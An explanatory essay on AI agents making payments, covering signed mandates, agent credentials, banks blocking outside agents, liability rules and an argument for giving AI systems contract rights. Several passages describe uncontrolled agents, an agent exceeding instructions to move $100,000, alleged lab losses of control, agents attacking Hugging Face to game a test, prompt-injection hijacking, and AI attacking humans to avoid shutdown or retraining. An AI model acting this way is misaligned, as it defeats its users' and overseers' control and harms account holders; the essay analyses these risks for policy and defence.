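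Suppose Maya tells her agent to buy a pair of trainers that go on sale overnight, from one named shop and for at most $200. The agent drafts two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* then requires a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on fixed code with no language model, to show Maya the terms. If she agrees, the mandates are digitally signed with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and whether the text has changed since.

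These first mandates are "open", because they don't yet refer to a particular order. They contain Maya's conditions, the agent's public key and, preferably, an early expiry time. When the trainers go on sale for $199, the shop signs a description of the order. The agent then writes "closed" mandates for exactly that order and signs them with its own key.

The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, the firm that supplies Maya's payment details. This could be the bank that issued her card. The provider checks the signatures, amount, payee and expiry time. If they are all in order, it releases a payment credential for this purchase. The shop compares the purchase mandates with the order it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to that order. The issuer then approves or declines the card payment as usual. If a check fails, the agent receives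 a signed error message and the purchase stops.

| What goes wrong | Why the payment fails |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay $230 | The amount is above the signed limit |
| The agent tries to pay another shop | The payee isn't on the signed list |
| Someone changes the limit to $2,000 | The signature no longer matches the text |
| A forged agent presents a copy of Maya's mandate | It can't sign with the key that the mandate names |
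| The agent tries to pay a week later | The mandate has expired |

The amount limit doesn't stop every overspend. If an agent buys two pairs of trainers for $199 each, both purchases pass the check. AP2 forbids reusing the mandate this way, but a faulty agent might do it anyway. Under AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, the credential provider, the card network and the processor may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a total budget for regular purchases, which works only if someone adds up the earlier payments.

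The same document lists an expiry time but no field for revoking a mandate early. If Maya changes her mind at midnight, she has to stop the payment through her agent, her wallet or her bank. The checks also can't establish that the agent understood her. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand.

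### Who vouches for the agent, and who pays for its mistakes

AP2's *Agent Authorization* offers two ways to establish trust in a mandate. An outside issuer, such as a bank, can give Maya a digital credential that she uses to authorise any agent she likes. Or the company that provides the agent can vouch for her consent. The second arrangement is simpler, but it requires every shop and bank to decide which agent providers to trust. If few of them trusted a provider, its agents would struggle to make purchases, much as a merchant struggles to take card payments when few acquirers will accept it.

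In the Visa and Mastercard schemes, the card networks do more of the vouching for agents. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) describes how the networks register agents, use signatures to distinguish them from malicious bots, and give them tokens to use instead of card numbers. Mastercard also worked with Google to develop a format called Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, explains that AP2 sets out what a user has authorised, and Verifiable Intent gives banks and merchants proof of it.

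The third design, for companies, comes from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of codes that identify companies in financial transactions. Its *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes an Agent Mandate Credential, which a company officer would issue to an agent instead of giving it the company's bank password. For example, a chief financial officer could let an agent exchange currency up to a fixed amount for three months. The payment firm would trace the credential from the agent through the officer to the company, then confirm that nobody had revoked it.

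| Design | Who vouches for the agent | Who pays when it errs |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The issuer of the user's credential, or the agent's provider | Not specified, but signed records serve as evidence |
| Visa and Mastercard | The card network | Depends on card rules, contracts and consumer law |
| GLEIF | An officer of the company that uses it | Depends on contracts and existing law |

None of these designs fully settles who pays when a purchase goes wrong. If Maya's agent buys the wrong size for $199, the records will include her authorisation for a purchase of up to $200, which may help the shop more than her. American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if the buyer had the cardholder's authority. It is unclear how this exception applies to software that misread its instructions. By contrast, a bank that approved a $230 purchase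 under a $200 mandate would have trouble blaming Maya.

GLEIF thinks existing law is broadly adequate and that what is missing is proof of who authorised what. It also reports that lawyers expect providers to use their terms of service to push losses onto users as far as the law allows. Davidovic and Tourpe are less confident in existing law, because current rules make it hard to distinguish unauthorised use from a user's negligence when an agent misdirects money.

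Revoking an agent's authority may not stop its payments immediately, because fetching up-to-date records for every payment is slow. GLEIF estimates that a payment firm can verify a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond with recently saved records, but needs several seconds if it must fetch them all again. For 28 million consumer payments a day, using saved records would require less than one server, while fetching fresh ones could require thousands. Firms will therefore want to save the records. If they update them hourly, an agent that makes a $5 payment every minute could spend up to $300 after its owner has revoked its authority.

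### The IMF note on agents and payments

In an April 2026 note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe divide a payment into three layers. In the intent layer, an AI agent turns a goal such as "buy the cheapest suitable printer" into a specific request. In the authorization layer, fixed rules compare the request with the user's mandate, sanctions lists and other limits. In the settlement layer, the payment system moves the money.

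They would let AI work freely in the first layer and keep the other two rule-based. A language model can respond differently to the same request, and making its answers less varied doesn't guarantee that anyone can reproduce or legally interpret a particular decision. Under most payment law, a payment should also be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or their legal agent. A final payment may be impossible to reverse. A fixed rule can also be wrong, but an auditor can find it and see how it was applied.

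The boundary is less clear in practice. Banks have used machine learning to score payments for fraud since the 1990s. A bank that declines every payment with a score above 90 is following a fixed rule, but a statistical model produced the score. Davidovic and Tourpe allow such models to inform the decision as long as the models don't make the final authorization. That distinction would make little difference to the Nairobi furniture importer whose payment scores just above the threshold.

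Davidovic and Tourpe see a gap in current checks because banks designed KYC and multi-factor authentication for people who approve their own payments, and trained fraud models on human behaviour. They want regulators to consider the implications of a shift to "know your agent" (KYA), in which financial bots would have verified identities linked to legal entities. Payment systems would check both the agent's identity and the authority its user had delegated. For high-value or high-risk payments, Davidovic and Tourpe favour human approval and ways to interrupt an agent before settlement.

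The note "does not seek to draw definitive conclusions or propose prescriptive policy measures", and its views are not necessarily those of the IMF. Some press reports nevertheless presented it as an IMF demand. Some confusion is understandable, because the note later states that policymakers "should" monitor agents in real time and keep logs of their activity.

### Agent IDs and common standards

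A mandate describes what an agent may do. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader kind of identification, in which each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have an ID linked to information about it. A business could check the system's safety certifications before dealing with it, and an investigator could find out whom to contact to shut it down. They thought IDs were most justified for systems that could have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments.

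Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) included IDs in a wider proposal, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They argued that besides training agents to behave well, society needs systems outside the agents to link actions to people, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. The legal identity behind an agent matters because a person who expects to be held responsible has more reason to prevent misuse.

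GLEIF doubts that the industry will soon agree on a lasting identity for each agent. An agent may change its model, tools or instructions within a week, and several agents may share one task. GLEIF suggests focusing on who authorised an action and what limits they set. That may be enough for a payment dispute, but an investigator would still need an agent ID to tell whether the same agent caused ten incidents.

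Several organisations began work on common rules in 2026. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance to keep the protocol independent of any one platform, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. One FIDO working group covers how users delegate tasks to agents, and its chairs at launch came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. Another covers payments, and its chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. These companies have the expertise and customers to make a standard work, but they have an interest in rules that suit their own products.

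The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has published early proposals. IETF's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), a September draft, proposes a record of an agent's mandate, constraints and period of validity. IETF's *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (2026) would extend OAuth, which websites already use to give apps limited access to an account. Both are Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months and are not adopted standards.

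Public bodies are at an early stage too. In January 2026 Singapore published a governance framework that advises organisations to limit agents' access to tools and data and to decide when a human must approve an action. In February the American standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including how they are identified and authorized.

### Agents that present no credential

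These controls apply only to an agent that presents a mandate. An uncontrolled agent could instead type a card number into an ordinary checkout page, as a person would. AP2 allows shops that don't support mandates to fall back on their usual checkout. This makes sense while few shops support mandates, but adding them doesn't stop an offender who can still use an ordinary checkout.

Voluntary credentials might still make uncontrolled agents easier to find. Suppose a bank can recognise automated behaviour, and one in 1,001 of the agents it sees is uncontrolled. If 95 per cent of the lawful agents begin to carry credentials, the bank can set those aside, leaving 50 lawful agents for each uncontrolled one. The chance that an agent without a credential is uncontrolled rises about twentyfold, to one in 51. That would justify checking the agent more closely but not refusing it automatically, and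 the approach only works if the bank can recognise software.

An uncontrolled agent could also have a genuine credential. A supporter could sign a mandate for it, much as Americans lent their names to North Korean programmers. Or an agent could keep using a mandate after its owner had died or lost control of the agent. The signature identifies who accepted responsibility at the time, but not who controls the agent now. GLEIF acknowledges that there is no solution yet for proving that a running agent still has the configuration its owner authorised. Its proposed pilot for supplier payments excludes agents that copy themselves. If a copy had the original's secret key, both could sign valid payments, and only a firm that tracked their combined spending would notice.

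Credentials should work much better against an agent that starts out under someone's control and depends on their money. A company that gives its agent $500 a month can revoke the mandate when the agent misbehaves, without waiting for a court or tracing the server. Even if nobody notices the problem, the loss stops when the budget runs out or the mandate expires. But this protection ends once the agent has its own income and a wallet its owner can't control.

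### Companies run by software

An agent might get around the need for a human principal by controlling a company. In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that American law already made this possible through the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. A person forms an LLC and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a computer program decides. The person then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. Because the company can own property and sign contracts, the program can in effect do so too.

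LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argued that companies run by AI programs would make AI considerably more dangerous. A program could use a company's identity to trade and accumulate wealth without revealing that no human was in charge. He expected these companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over human-run companies because a state would have no human controllers to punish.

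LoPucki also doubted that any one government could enforce a ban on companies controlled by programs. Most countries have some form of company that a program could control, and a company can move its registration if one government objects. Governments also compete for registration fees and often don't know who controls the companies they register.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Scherer (2018) disputed Bayern's reading of the law. American LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, and Scherer doubted that courts would let an operating agreement override this to create a company without people. Bayern (2019) replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that critics overestimate how easily anyone could challenge a company that satisfies the statute. He added that the method has to work in only one jurisdiction and that lawyers could achieve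 much the same result in other ways.

A memberless company would still have trouble opening an American bank account, because the bank must identify someone who runs it. GLEIF's design also requires a human officer to issue the agent's credential. The program would therefore have to find someone to fill that role, as the GT Group found Lu Zhang.

If a program can find such a person, it hardly needs Bayern's method. A company with a real but passive owner hides the program's control just as well and raises no difficult question of company law, so LoPucki's point about concealment holds even if Scherer is right about LLCs. A payment firm could verify every signature from the agent back to the company and still not know that the officer signs whatever the program requests. An ownership register wouldn't reveal this either.

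### Refusing payments without a credential

A government could require a credential for every payment an AI agent makes. An uncontrolled agent would then have a stronger reason to pass as a person, so the rule would work only if people had to prove they were people when they paid. European banks already ask customers to confirm many online payments with two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. But an agent that controls the phone, or has help from someone who does, can supply both.

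Requiring stricter proof of identity would mostly inconvenience lawful customers. Suppose one payment in a million comes from an uncontrolled agent, and 2 per cent of lawful payments come from people without acceptable proof. Out of 100 million payments, the requirement would block about two million lawful ones and at most 100 from uncontrolled agents, since agents with borrowed credentials would still get through.

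Some of those people would have no other way to comply. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people worldwide had no official proof of identity. Others have documents but can't use the required phone or app. Some disabled people may come to rely on agents for their shopping, and they could also be cut off if a small provider failed to get onto a trusted list.

Everyone would lose privacy. Today a woman planning to leave a violent husband can buy a prepaid card with cash and use it to pay for a phone service he doesn't know about. If the card required a verified identity, the payment would create a record linked to her name. AP2 limits what each firm sees by letting an agent reveal only the parts of a mandate needed for a particular check. The shop wouldn't see unrelated instructions, but a firm that handles all her payments could still connect those payments.

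*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) suggested a way for people to prove that they are human without revealing who they are. A trusted organisation would issue each person one credential, and cryptography would prevent websites from linking its uses. That could protect the woman's privacy, although she would still have to satisfy the issuer once. But a person could sell or lend the credential to an agent, and the privacy protections would make that person harder to trace.

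A refusal rule would also have to cover stablecoins, since sellers that use x402 don't need to know who is paying them. If it covered only banks and cards, agents with crypto wallets could keep buying from those sellers, while people without documents would lose their cards.

A government could limit the harm by requiring credentials only for large purchases of computing power. Few people without identity documents rent $5,000 worth of processors, so sellers would turn away far fewer lawful customers. But an agent could split a $5,000 purchase among ten sellers at $500 each, as the nail-salon owner split her cash deposits, and no single seller would see the total.

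## Banks and merchants that refuse AI agents

While standards bodies were still drafting credentials for AI agents, many people began using agents that had none. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can act on websites for its user. Americans downloaded it 2.5 million times between 8 and 19 September, according to American Banker figures cited in Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026). Some people gave agents their bank account passwords, and in October several of the largest American banks said they would turn such agents away.

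### What the banks and merchants did

The announcements began on 13 October, when JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let outside agents into its systems. *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) quotes him as saying, "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them." National Law Review, The Paypers and PYMNTS describe how the firms' policies differ.

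| Firm | Agents that log in as the customer | What the firm still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Refuses them | Reading balances through data firms such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Refuses them | Limited reading through some data firms |
| Bank of America | Restricts them while it works out who is liable | Reading through authorised connections |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks them | Plans a connection for balances and research, but not for moving money |
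| Wells Fargo | Accepts them at the customer's risk | Payments too, though it can cut off an agent at any time |

Morgan Stanley also began to block outside agents, according to Axios. Wells Fargo's terms, effective 24 November, don't block agents, although some accounts, including Jones Walker's, list the bank among those that do. Wells Fargo instead treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do.

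Other banks refuse agents and also make the customer pay if one gets through. From January 2027, JPMorgan's agreement will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. Citi, Citizens and PNC made similar changes in November, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

Reports disagree about how often Schwab blocks AI agents. International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* quotes its chief executive, Rick Wurster, as saying it blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* gives ten to twenty blocks a week, while PYMNTS reports that Schwab blocks Muse alone dozens of times a week. If Wurster meant ten to twenty for each of several agents, the total could be in the dozens, but the figure for Muse would still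 look too high. All of these numbers are small for a firm that holds $13.3 trillion for its clients.

Some merchants also restrict AI agents. Amazon accused Muse of breaking its rules in September, and Delta no longer lets agents book flights, according to IT之家's *划清界限*. Yelp admits only agents whose makers pay for access. Amazon has also sent demands to Perplexity, an AI company, over a browser that can shop for its user. Target allows agents but treats their purchases as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

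### Telling an agent from its owner

When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank receives the right password and often the right one-time code, which the customer has also passed on. The agent then has all the customer's permissions, and the bank has no separate record of what the agent did. Jones Walker warns that some agents use browsers that reveal little about who is running them, and that some may imitate human typing and clicking.

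Opinions differ on how often banks notice AI agents. A contributor to Digital Transactions (2026) whose company works with banks said in June that banks "cannot reliably distinguish" a customer from an agent. But Gulf News reports that a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by such agents. Detection probably depends on the agent. A popular assistant may connect from its maker's servers, which a bank can learn to recognise, but a bank couldn't identify an agent running on the customer's own laptop that way.

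Schwab's count covers only the attempts it detected. If one in 10,000 of the people who downloaded Muse in those first two weeks had it try a Schwab account once a week, Schwab would receive 250 attempts. So either very few people try this, or Schwab misses most attempts. Wurster takes the low number as a sign that people don't yet trust AI with their accounts. Schwab could check how many attempts it misses by having staff send test agents to its login page and counting how many it stops, much as researchers tested spam sellers by placing orders.

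An uncontrolled agent would have more reason to disguise itself than Muse does, so a block that works mainly on easily recognised agents will stop lawful ones first.

### Agents that customers sent, and agents that nobody sent

On 22 October Axios reported that banks had detected AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. Many versions of the story did not distinguish among agents that were following instructions, agents that had exceeded them, and agents that no customer had sent.

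Customers seem to have sent most of the agents themselves. They shared their passwords, which may have broken the bank's terms but isn't a break-in. Reuters' banking source cautioned against automatically calling such activity unauthorised.

Some agents reportedly did more than their customers had asked. Jones Walker gives the example of an agent that reset a customer's password, changed which accounts could approve transfers, and moved $100,000 without full approval. The firm names neither the bank nor a source, so the example is better evidence of what banks fear than of what has happened. The Reuters and Axios reports did not confirm that any customer had lost money.

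There is the least evidence for agents acting without anyone's instruction. According to Axios' sources, some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer. An Axios reporter later suggested in a CBS interview that some had entered accounts without permission, according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026). But an agent can appear to act independently because its user gave it a vague instruction and left it unattended. The bank would have to ask the customer, who might not remember exactly what they had authorised. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", according to Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*.

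On 18 November Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". According to NDTV, she said her office had contacted Arizona banks, but she wouldn't name them or the other AI companies. Infobae reports that she did not say what the agents had done or identify any affected customers. The investigation has so far produced no public evidence that an uncontrolled agent entered a bank account.

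California had sued OpenAI two days earlier, but over cyberattacks such as the one on Hugging Face. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. If the allegation is true, uncontrolled agents are a more realistic danger than the banking reports alone suggest, but it doesn't show that any agent has gained access to a bank.

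### The banks' cheap deposits

Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Many people never move their money to accounts that pay more interest, but an agent could do it for them every night. American checking accounts pay about 0.1 per cent interest on average, while some online accounts pay 3.3 to 5 per cent. A household with $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year and could earn $400 at 4 per cent.

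Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that agents could drain the cheap deposits banks use to fund loans. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 per cent on all of that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Customers will always keep some cash on hand for bills, though, and if only a tenth of the deposits were affected, the cost would be less than $5 billion.

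Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the fear of an exodus "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online in minutes. He may well believe this, since his bank holds many of these deposits and hasn't imposed an outright block. But he was speaking to investors, whom he had reason to reassure.

Refusing agents that move money protects both customers and deposits, so the October policies don't show which mattered more. A better test would be how a bank treats transfers to the customer's own savings account at another bank. A thief gains little from such a transfer, but the bank loses the deposit. A bank worried mainly about theft could allow these transfers early, with a limit on the amount, while one worried mainly about losing deposits would allow them last. JPMorgan evidently doesn't object to all automatic transfers, since it is building its own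 tool to move idle cash, called Smart Cash, but it can control that software in a way it can't control Meta's.

Amazon and Delta also refuse agents and have no deposits to lose, so the risk of losing deposits can't be the whole explanation. But merchants have commercial interests of their own, as Yelp's charge for access suggests.

### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

The banks mainly argue that they could have to pay for mistakes by software they neither chose nor controlled. "Something could go wrong and who's liable?" Wurster asked. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to approve any money leaving an account, according to International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. A bank earns nothing extra when a customer uses an agent, so even a small expected loss is a reason to refuse.

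Supporters of agents reply that customers are entitled to get help with their own accounts. The investor David Sacks said that most of the activity Axios described was people sharing passwords with agents, and that banks should support agents that follow their users' instructions. He pointed to American Express, which lets customers connect their accounts to Muse and withdraw its access later. He accepted read-only access as a sensible first step. Meta says it is developing a protocol, Poppy, that would let an agent tell a company it is acting for a customer. But if banks refuse every agent that identifies itself, makers and users will have a reason to hide their agents.

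Robinhood, an American brokerage, offers a compromise. It keeps an agent's money in a separate account with set limits and a switch to stop the agent, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The customer still bears the risk, but someone who puts $500 in the account can't lose the $20,000 they keep elsewhere.

The law is unclear when an agent has the customer's full access. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits a customer's losses when somebody else moves money without permission. The limit generally doesn't apply if the customer gave that person the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Jones Walker points out that the rule was written only for transfers made by a "person".

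Suppose a customer gives an agent her password to compare savings rates, and it sends $5,000 to the wrong account. If a court treats the agent like a friend who borrowed the password, she bears the loss. The banks wrote their new terms to get the same result. She would have a stronger case if a criminal had taken over the agent with instructions hidden on a web page, because she never gave the criminal access. Citi's terms reportedly make her responsible even then, but a bank's terms don't automatically override federal consumer protection.

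The Paypers reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. The Federal Reserve declined to comment. On 4 November the OCC, which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners that calls AI "super intelligence". Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says the framework mostly covers AI that banks use themselves and creates no new requirements. The framework warns that a simple agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts text. It mentions outside agents that a bank doesn't control, but doesn't tell banks whether to admit them.

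A rule on open banking could have more effect. In October 2024 the CFPB, the federal consumer finance agency, required banks to share account data with firms their customers had authorised, through dedicated connections and without charging fees. The rule was meant to replace password sharing. Banking groups sued, a federal court blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date, in April 2026, passed without effect. The agency sent a revised proposal for White House review in August. It has not yet decided who counts as a customer's authorised representative or whether banks may charge for access. If agents qualify, banks would find it harder to shut them out of account data. But if banks can also charge high fees, they could discourage agents without refusing them.

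### Kraakman's conditions applied to AI agents

The banks restricted agents although no law required them to. Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeper liability determine whether the law should require firms to keep out uncontrolled agents.

He wanted gatekeepers only where ordinary penalties can't deter the misconduct. His condition rules out a special duty to stop agents like Muse, because a court can make the user or the company behind the agent pay. An uncontrolled agent may have no such person behind it, so it comes much closer to meeting the condition. But apart from the attack on Hugging Face, there is little record of serious harm by such agents, so it makes sense to start with cheap measures.

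Banks already have reason to stop an agent from stealing customers' money, though less if their terms make the customer bear the loss. They have almost no reason of their own to stop an uncontrolled agent that uses an accomplice's account and pays its bills, because it looks like a good customer. The law could require banks to stop such agents, but they would struggle to comply because the agent's payments may look like any small company's. If banks were penalized for each failure, they would probably refuse many lawful customers whose spending looked automated. Banks are therefore poor at finding uncontrolled agents, though they can close an agent's account once someone else has identified it.

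**Card networks** would be harder to replace because there are few of them. Visa and Mastercard earn money when agents shop, so they want agents that merchants can trust, but they lose nothing when an unlabelled agent pays with a valid card. Their rules work best on sellers. Mastercard already requires adult sites to verify the people in their videos, and it could require companies that sell computing power to identify large buyers. Acquirers would enforce the rule for fear of penalties. But a seller could avoid the rule by accepting stablecoins. A lawful seller that lost its card account by mistake would also have little chance to object.

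Stablecoin issuers can freeze an agent's tokens even if the agent has no bank, accomplice or name, and a freeze costs them little. But the address and balance an issuer sees don't show whether a person controls the wallet, and the issuer has little private reason to find out. The law can therefore achieve more by requiring issuers to act quickly on a court order, as the GENIUS Act does, than by requiring them to find agents themselves. An agent that expected a freeze could still switch to Bitcoin within minutes.

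Cloud companies come closest to meeting the conditions, at least for agents that rent powerful processors. They have no private reason to refuse a tenant who pays, so a duty would change what they do. Closing the account also stops the agent from running there, whereas freezing its wallet only stops it from paying. The agent has to keep buying computing power for as long as it runs, so the company has many chances to notice something. Relatively few customers rent large numbers of processors, so checking them would inconvenience fewer people than checking everyone who has a debit card.

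Even so, a duty on cloud companies in one country would miss agents that rented servers abroad, stole computing power or used an accomplice. A cloud company might have to inspect its customers' work to find out what is running on its machines, and customers such as hospitals and law firms would object. Requiring cloud companies to identify large buyers and respond quickly to reports of an uncontrolled agent would be more reasonable than requiring them to detect every such agent.

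### Letting AI systems make contracts

All these measures are meant to keep uncontrolled agents out of the economy. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued for nearly the opposite. Their argument is about future AI systems that have their own goals and can do most of the work people do, not about shopping assistants.

Their argument starts from the possibility that people might switch off or retrain an AI system whose goals differ from human goals, and that the system might harm people to prevent it. Each side does better by striking first, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising peace doesn't solve it, because neither side can rely on the other to keep its promise.

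Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI agents the right to make contracts, own property and sue. People and AI agents could then trade, with courts to enforce their bargains, and either side would lose the gains from future trade if it attacked the other. They think that giving AI agents only a right not to be switched off would achieve less, because people would get nothing in return.

In an invented example, trade is worth 3 a year to an AI system, and attacking is worth 10 once but ends all trade. If trade has an 80 per cent chance each year of continuing into the next, it is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 15 in total, and the system does better by not attacking. If the chance is 60 per cent, trade is worth only 7.5, and the system does better by attacking. If every bank, shop and cloud company refuses the system, trade is worth nothing, so any gain from attacking makes it the better choice.

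This bears on Kraakman's condition about penalties. An agent with $50,000 in a bank account has money to lose and could compensate anyone it harmed. Refusing it an account therefore removes one way of controlling it and gives it more reason to steal.

One objection to Salib and Goldstein's bargain is that trade can make an AI system more dangerous. A system that earns money can buy processors and run more copies of itself. It could cooperate only until it was strong enough to win, so the bargain could fail when people most needed it. If growth raised the value of attacking from 10 to 30, trade would have to be worth more than 6 a year to keep the peace, even with an 80 per cent chance of continuing each year.

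Courts would also have trouble enforcing contracts against software. If an agent owes damages, it could move its money to a copy that the court doesn't know about and let the original go bankrupt. Its creditors would need a reliable way to link the copies.

The argument also works only if the agent cares about its future income. Many current agents stop when they finish a task, so the threat of losing trade next year would not deter them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to get a good result on a test, and it is hard to see how a bank account would have changed that.

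A government could take a middle course between excluding every agent and giving them all full rights. It could let a registered agent hold a small account, require a deposit against any harm it caused, and continue to refuse unregistered agents. An agent that valued its income would then have a reason to register. But governments would first have to change the rule that a bank must identify a beneficial owner.
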